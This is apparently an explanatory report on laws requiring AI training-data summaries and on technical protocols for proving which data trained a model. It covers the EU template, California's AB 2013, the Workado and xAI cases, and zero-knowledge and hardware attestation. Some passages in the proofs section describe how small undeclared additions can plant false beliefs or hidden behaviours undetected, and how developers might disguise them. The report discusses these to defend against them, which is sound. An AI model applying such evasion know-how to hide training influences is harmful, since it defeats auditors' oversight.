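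OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes the rest by type. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. But its training data includes material written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so it may have learned some of what those models had learned by training on their text.

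The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is the most detailed of the four. It covers the open model Apertus 1.5, names the large datasets, gives their licences and links to a full list of the pretraining datasets. For fine-tuning, it only links to the code that prepares the data, and in July 2026 the code for version 1.5's text data was still "soon to come". The institute also ticked "yes" for web crawling and for synthetic data without describing either.

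| Model | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | "Publicly available content" and third-party datasets, with no stage given | Not separated | Not mentioned |
| Inflection AI's models | Broad categories | Broad categories | Not mentioned |
| GPT-6 Astra | One dataset named, the rest by type | Some described, but not separated | None, according to OpenAI |
| Apertus 1.5 | Large datasets named, with a link to a full list | Links to code | "N/A" |

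The institute names Apertus's datasets, so readers can look them up. The training text comes mainly from web pages in more than 1,000 languages. The institute removed toxic pages and filtered most datasets for quality, but it doesn't describe any check for medical accuracy. The only medical dataset it names consists of images with descriptions.

A developer's advertising can also give a different impression from its technical documents. In June 2026 Microsoft said it had trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". Willison wondered whether this meant Microsoft had avoided unlicensed web text, but found in its technical paper that most of the web text came from Microsoft's own crawl of about 1.2 trillion pages, which filtering reduced to 794 billion. Common Crawl supplied another 24.2 billion. A buyer who read only the announcement could easily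 have concluded that the model was not trained on the open web.

### Scoring the two stages separately

The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, scores pretraining data and fine-tuning data separately. Blankvoort explains that the two stages serve different purposes and that developers often disclose only the fine-tuning data, a gap that a single score could hide.

When developers build on a model that someone has already fine-tuned, the index's standard for full openness covers every dataset in the chain. Blankvoort says developers often claim their models are fully open while obscuring parts of this chain. He also distinguishes four levels of disclosure, which would be useful to different people. The last column of the table applies them to a health chatbot.

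| What the developer publishes | Main use, according to Blankvoort | What a patient's advocate could learn |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | Assessing rights | Whether the data included health forums |
| Exact mixture | Theoretical evaluation | How much of the text came from them |
| Filtering method | Replication | What the developer tried to remove |
| Full dataset | Open-source development | What the pages said about antibiotics and colds |

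The index accepts any one of the four as satisfactory. A good score for data therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the data.

### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, set out the timetable:

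- From 2 August 2025, providers must publish a summary for each new model.
- From 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce the duty.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

Providers fill in a six-page template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". They can report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They also name large public datasets and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, list the websites that supplied the most data.

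The template is least informative about text licensed from publishers, the kind of source that health companies advertise. For this text it has only a yes-or-no question, boxes for the type of media and space for optional comments, so a developer could disclose a medical publisher's whole archive with two ticks. The template also groups data by how the developer obtained it, not by training stage, so a developer can complete every field without revealing which data it used for pretraining and which for fine-tuning.

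Providers don't always give the detail the form calls for. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed categories instead, including "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites". The second category might include health forums, but a reader can't tell.

Compliance has improved from a very low level. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively in January 2026 and found five summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grew out of their work, now lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab found none. The lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness. Apertus 1.5 received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. The 46 models without summaries include GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI released for others to build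 on.

The AI Office is investigating compliance, according to the lab, and providers that break the rules risk fines. But the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the office will check only whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, not whether it used any particular content.

### California's AB 2013

California's law applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 and offered to the public, free or paid. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind these systems. The law's text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists 12 topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. The list doesn't include accuracy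 or require developers to separate pretraining data from fine-tuning data.

The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. It also excludes a hospital's medical staff from its definition of "members of the public", so the law may not cover a tool offered only to hospital doctors.

In practice, a "high-level" summary can disclose very little. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in one short page. It says they learned from public data, partners' data, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens", but it doesn't name any specific source.

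AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI may help settle how much detail the state can demand under AB 2013.

xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property by exposing trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which helps people compare systems and see where biases might come from, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's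 *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organisation's brief supporting the law.

On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One of the judges asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not ruled by 28 November, so the disclosure duty remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling would leave the main constitutional claims open.

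### Companies that fine-tune someone else's model

A company selling a health chatbot often starts with another developer's model. The company can itself count as a developer under California's law, which includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use, including by fine-tuning that materially changes what the system does. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify other developers' models to check whether the law applies to them.

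However, the duty covers data "used by the developer". A company that fine-tuned an open model on clinical guidelines would have to describe the guidelines, but on the most natural reading it wouldn't have to describe the web pages that someone else used for pretraining. The 12 topics also don't include the name of the base model. The company could therefore comply fully with a statement that mentions only reputable sources.

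The EU's template (European Commission, 2025) has a field called "Model dependencies", where the provider of a fine-tuned model must name the model it was fine-tuned from and link to that model's summary if one is available. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), for example, states that the model comes from MAI-Code-1-Flash, which in turn comes from MAI-Thinking-1.

A fine-tuned model's summary may name a base model that has no public summary yet. SpeakLeash's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names Mistral 7B v0.2 as the starting point for the Polish model Bielik v3. Mistral 7B came out before the duty to publish a summary began, so its developer has until August 2027 to publish one.

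Most companies that fine-tune probably don't have to fill in the template. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the K2-Horizon models pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, that threshold would be roughly 7 trillion tokens of further training. The experiment by Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of machine-written documents.

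Under the two laws, a company that fine-tunes a model lightly may be required to describe its own data in California but not in Europe, while the base model's developer describes the pretraining data in a separate document. Patients can connect the two descriptions only if they know which base model the company used. If the company doesn't say, they have to rely on the outside tests that match a model to its base.

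### The Workado case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, has brought a case over a claim about training data. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC, the company said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In an April 2025 complaint, the agency alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text.

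Workado also "did not build, train or finetune" the model, according to the complaint as quoted by CyberScoop. It took the model from Hugging Face, a public repository, so it was making claims about training that somebody else had done. A health company does the same when it describes all the training behind a chatbot built on another firm's model.

The legal charge, however, was about accuracy. According to the FTC's analysis of the settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), Workado advertised more than 98% accuracy, but testing on non-academic AI-generated text found about 53%. The FTC alleged that the accuracy claim was false, misleading or unsupported, and used the training data to explain why the tool couldn't perform as advertised.

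The final order, which the commissioners approved 3–0 in August 2025, has the same focus. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection products work. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report on its compliance. The order has no separate rule about training-data claims, and because Workado settled, no court decided whether a false claim about training data would be illegal by itself.

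The case is still a warning for anyone who advertises reputable training sources. Academic writing is a respectable source, but training on it didn't make the detector reliable on marketing copy. If a company's claim to have trained its chatbot on medical journals implies that the chatbot gives reliable advice, the FTC could plausibly ask for evidence that the advice is reliable, as well as evidence that the company used the journals.

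A later dispute over training data arose in a copyright case against Meta. The company had told the plaintiffs that it used nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, to train its AI. In September 2026 the judge said the likelihood that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta made this disclosure to opponents in a lawsuit, not to customers, but the judge gave it a kind of scrutiny that the AI Office doesn't plan to apply to public summaries.

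### Accountable but unverified

Published statements can contain plain errors. Microsoft's (2025) data summary for MAI-DS-R1, a language model, says text "is not part of the training data". But according to the model card, Microsoft post-trained it from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to reduce political restrictions on its answers and strengthen its protections against harm, which would be very hard to do without text. Microsoft may only have filled in the form badly, but it was still able to publish the error.

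A signed and dated statement is still useful because it commits a named company to an account that journalists can compare with its technical papers, as Willison did, and that regulators or courts can use against it if it proves false. A vague statement such as "publicly available content" is much less useful because it could hardly be proved false. A list of named datasets could be contradicted if the model reproduced even one string planted on a site the list doesn't cover.

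Readers can't tell from a list of training data, even a true and complete one, how the model will answer. To check the developer's claim that the listed data produced the model's weights, they need evidence from the training run itself.

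## Proving which data produced a model

A proof of training data is a protocol that lets a developer convince a checker that stated data produced a given set of weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea. It builds on proof of learning, a 2021 method that lets a company show it did the work of training a model it claims to own. Proof of learning only has to defeat forgers who use less computing power than the original training run. A company that wants to hide its training data might use more, so a proof of training data has to defeat those forgers too.

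Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so Choi and colleagues combined tests of the whole run that need little compute with reruns of selected parts.

### From a committed dataset to a checked run

The protocol relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives an unrelated code. By publishing a hash, a developer commits to a file without revealing it. The protocol has six steps:

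1. The developer hashes every document d, adds a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed: s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).
2. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer holds out the last documents in that order for comparison.
3. The developer trains the model, saving a checkpoint at regular intervals.
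4. The developer gives the checker the documents, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The checker recalculates the seed, starting weights and order, then tests a sample of documents from each segment, meaning the training between two checkpoints.
6. The checker reruns suspicious segments and some random ones.

Without the seed, a forger could pick starting weights close to the finished model's, or invent documents that push the weights in any chosen direction. Because the seed depends on the documents, changing the documents later gives a different training order, which won't match the checkpoints.

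The tests in step 5 use a temporary form of overfitting. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it as

advantage = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

In an honest run, the advantage for a segment's documents is usually greatest at the checkpoint that ends the segment.

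The same measure gives an upper bound on how much of the claimed data a developer could have skipped. Suppose that during one segment, the advantage grows by less than some threshold for 10% of the held-out documents. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped a share κ of the segment, at least 10% × κ of the segment's claimed documents should fall below the threshold. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about 20%.

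Testing 1% of the documents takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training, not counting reruns.

### False claims caught and missed

Choi and colleagues tried to cheat their own protocol, using a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

| Attempted cheat | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining two runs to hide the early data of the second | A jump in the weights, and no trace of the documents before the join |
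| Inventing checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump | No overfitting to the claimed documents |
| Claiming documents the model never trained on | Too little overfitting, even with only 5% of a segment missing |
| Adding undeclared documents to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, which a rerun confirmed |

The overfitting test can't find undeclared documents, because the checker doesn't know which documents to test. Only reruns can confirm them, and small additions may go undetected. The smallest addition in the main experiments was 5% of a segment of about 490 million tokens. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model typically began to accept a false claim after 1 to 5 million tokens of documents about it, which is at most about 1% of such a segment.

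Random reruns are also unlikely to find undeclared text confined to a few segments. If 5 of 1,000 segments contain such text and the checker reruns 10 at random, the chance of picking an affected segment is about 5%. If half the segments contain it, the chance is over 99.9%. A developer might also edit the weights slightly and directly, or briefly train at a lower learning rate than reported to disguise a suspicious change. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden behaviours planted with a little data.

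### Exact replay and training logs

A checker who reruns the training has to tolerate small differences in the result, so small additions to the training data can go undetected. The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two runs with the same data and training procedure gradually diverge.

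In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this source of error by fixing the order of every sum and making the random numbers and document order independent of the hardware. They released a model with 1.61 billion weights, its pretraining data, and software that lets anyone rerun a training step on widely available hardware. The result should match the original bit for bit, so even one undeclared document in that step would almost certainly cause a mismatch. No volunteer could rerun all of the training, so the team asks many auditors to share the work. Any step that nobody has rerun could still contain undeclared text.

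In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer keep a log instead. At every training step, their software records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the documents, and it reruns some randomly chosen steps. A checker can then ask whether training included a particular document, such as a forum post. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, the log increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Their practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that writes the log, even though it runs on the developer's own machines.

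### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they have changed places. If you were guessing, you would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

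In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the hidden facts are the documents and the weights. The developer first commits to both. Software then rewrites each training step as equations that hold only if every calculation is correct, and combines the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the checker picks a random point from p possibilities, a false calculation therefore passes with probability of at most

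d / p

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a p of about 2²⁵⁴, which makes the chance negligible. Cryptographic commitments let the checker test the point without seeing the documents or weights.

Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far more work than doing it. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with only 10.1 million weights. Researchers have made proofs for language models more manageable by covering only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves most weights unchanged.

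Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a scheme whose final proof links together:

- a hash of the public starting weights
- a commitment to the dataset, including each example's source and licence
- the training program, including its learning rates and LoRA rank
- the selection of every batch from the committed dataset
- every update, in sequence, up to a hash of the finished weights.

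The proof can also show that the developer kept to a quota, such as a limit of 5% on examples labelled medical. The scheme requires rounded arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by between 2.2% and 3.0%.

| Scheme | Model | Time to prove one step | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Not named | 16.8 seconds at rank 8, 31.2 at rank 16 | Under 0.2 seconds for the whole run |
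| Liao and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 122 seconds, plus 156 for commitments | 1.9 seconds per step |
| Liao and colleagues | OPT, 13 billion weights | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 3.7 seconds per step |

Akgül and colleagues don't give the size of their model, so readers can't tell how their figures would grow with a larger one. The figures are also surprisingly low for a standard batch of 64 examples, given that Liao and colleagues needed over four minutes to prove a step with one example. Liao and colleagues' figures are a safer basis for planning because they are for named models.

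### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware avoids most of this overhead but requires trusting a chip manufacturer. A trusted execution environment isolates a running program from the rest of the computer. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Checking this signature remotely is called attestation. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, NVIDIA has extended this protection to its graphics processors. NVIDIA also encrypts the links between them.

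To attest a training run, a developer could run a program that hashes every document it reads, trains the model and hashes the resulting weights. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of four hospitals that pool patient records to train a diagnostic model. Secure hardware could keep the records private and certify which hospitals contributed. However, Allen and colleagues warn that attackers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing.

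Scale is another difficulty. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most secure environments run on ordinary processors, which are often too slow to train large models. Its design keeps the weights and checking code in the secure environment, sends the heavy calculations to ordinary graphics processors, and recalculates random samples of the results. Large pretraining runs also use many machines, and *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how developers build models, lists attestation across several training machines as future work.

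### A proved fine-tuning run

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a public base model on 40,000 articles from medical journals. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the base model, the articles and the training program. Afterwards, it publishes a hash of the finished weights and a valid proof that the fine-tuning used only those articles.

| Question | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
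| Which documents did the fine-tuning use? | Only the committed ones |
| Did they come from medical journals? | Nothing, unless someone independent has checked them |
| What did the base model learn from? | Nothing |
| Are the articles correct? | Nothing |
| Does the finished model say that antibiotics cure colds? | Nothing |
| Does the chatbot run these weights? | Nothing, without a further proof or attestation |

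In the scheme by Akgül and colleagues, the commitment covers each document's source label but can't prove that the label is true. A forum post labelled as a journal article would pass. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses this by linking a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving every training step. A signature still wouldn't guarantee that the data is accurate, since a publisher could sign a hoax like the bixonimania paper.

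A different proof could help an auditor check the model's answers. In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses any test text, then proves the model's loss on that text. The auditor could compare the loss on correct advice about colds with the loss on the myth without seeing the weights. For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, based on timings of the main operations. A lower loss on the correct advice would show that the model favours it, but not that the journals caused this. Testing the journals' effect would still require another fine-tuning run without them.

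### Why "no other data" needs an unbroken chain

Fine-tuning calculates the finished weights from the starting weights and the new documents:

W_finished = F(W_start, D_journals)

The proof covers F and D_journals. But pretraining produced the starting weights from other data:

W_start = G(W_random, D_pretraining)

The finished weights therefore depend on D_pretraining too. To prove that a model learned from "no other data", the developer needs a proof for every training stage, starting from weights that no data had influenced. Those starting weights must also be random in a way the developer couldn't steer, so Choi and colleagues derive them from the seed.

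The chain can branch. If another model wrote some of the training text, that model's training data also influenced the result. A full chain for GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have to include the training data of the three earlier models whose text it trained on. If fine-tuning used a model to predict human ratings, the chain would have to include that model's training data too.

For a model pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, like the larger K2-Horizon models, the costs might be roughly as follows, if the methods worked at that scale:

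| Method | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' tests, without reruns | As much as training on 286 billion tokens |
| Liu and Sharma's log | As much as training on up to 4.2 trillion tokens |
| Exact replay of every step | At least as much as the original training |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hundreds of times the original training |

The last row is an estimate based on the 803 seconds that Liao and colleagues needed per example for their OPT model with 13 billion weights. If each example contained 4,096 tokens, proving all 22 trillion would take about 137,000 years on one graphics processor. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ in total. At 150 trillion operations a second, that is about 360 years on one processor, so the proof would take almost 400 times as long. The real ratio would probably be higher, because pretraining changes every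 weight and the 803 seconds cover only LoRA updates.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can't create the missing part of the chain. Choi and colleagues' protocol needs the seed before training starts, so even the original developer can't apply it to a finished model. OPEN-1B's training history can be checked from the beginning, but its pretraining data includes web text. Even if a health chatbot built on it had an unbroken chain, that chain would disprove any claim that the chatbot learned only from medical journals.

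### Secrecy, expense and reinforcement learning

The 2023 protocol requires companies to hand over their data, code and weights, which they may refuse to do. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the checker only hashes and running the tests on a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide more. When Akgül and colleagues concealed which examples were in each batch, proving took 6.4% longer, and a classifier trained to guess the examples did no better than chance. But if the public can't see the documents, it has to rely on a publisher or auditor to say what they are.

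Others may object that the proofs take too much computation. For fine-tuning, the amount depends heavily on the method. Proving one pass through 40,000 examples, one at a time, would take about a year on a single processor at the rate for the OPT model, though several hundred processors could share the work and finish in days. Random checks take much less computation, and even a modest chance of exposure may deter a developer with a reputation to protect. But these checks work best against large-scale cheating, and a little text may be enough to teach a model a false medical claim.

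Reinforcement learning poses a more basic problem because the model trains on answers it generates during training. The developer can't commit to those answers in advance, so the defence based on a fixed document order doesn't apply. The developer could instead commit to the prompts, the scoring program and the random seeds, and a checker could then regenerate the answers by exact replay. Logging each batch as training uses it might also work. But Choi and colleagues left the problem open, and the newer systems described here were tested mainly on ordinary text prediction or supervised fine-tuning. Where people provide the scores, a developer can commit to every rating, but no proof of the computation can show whether a rater consulted a guideline before choosing.
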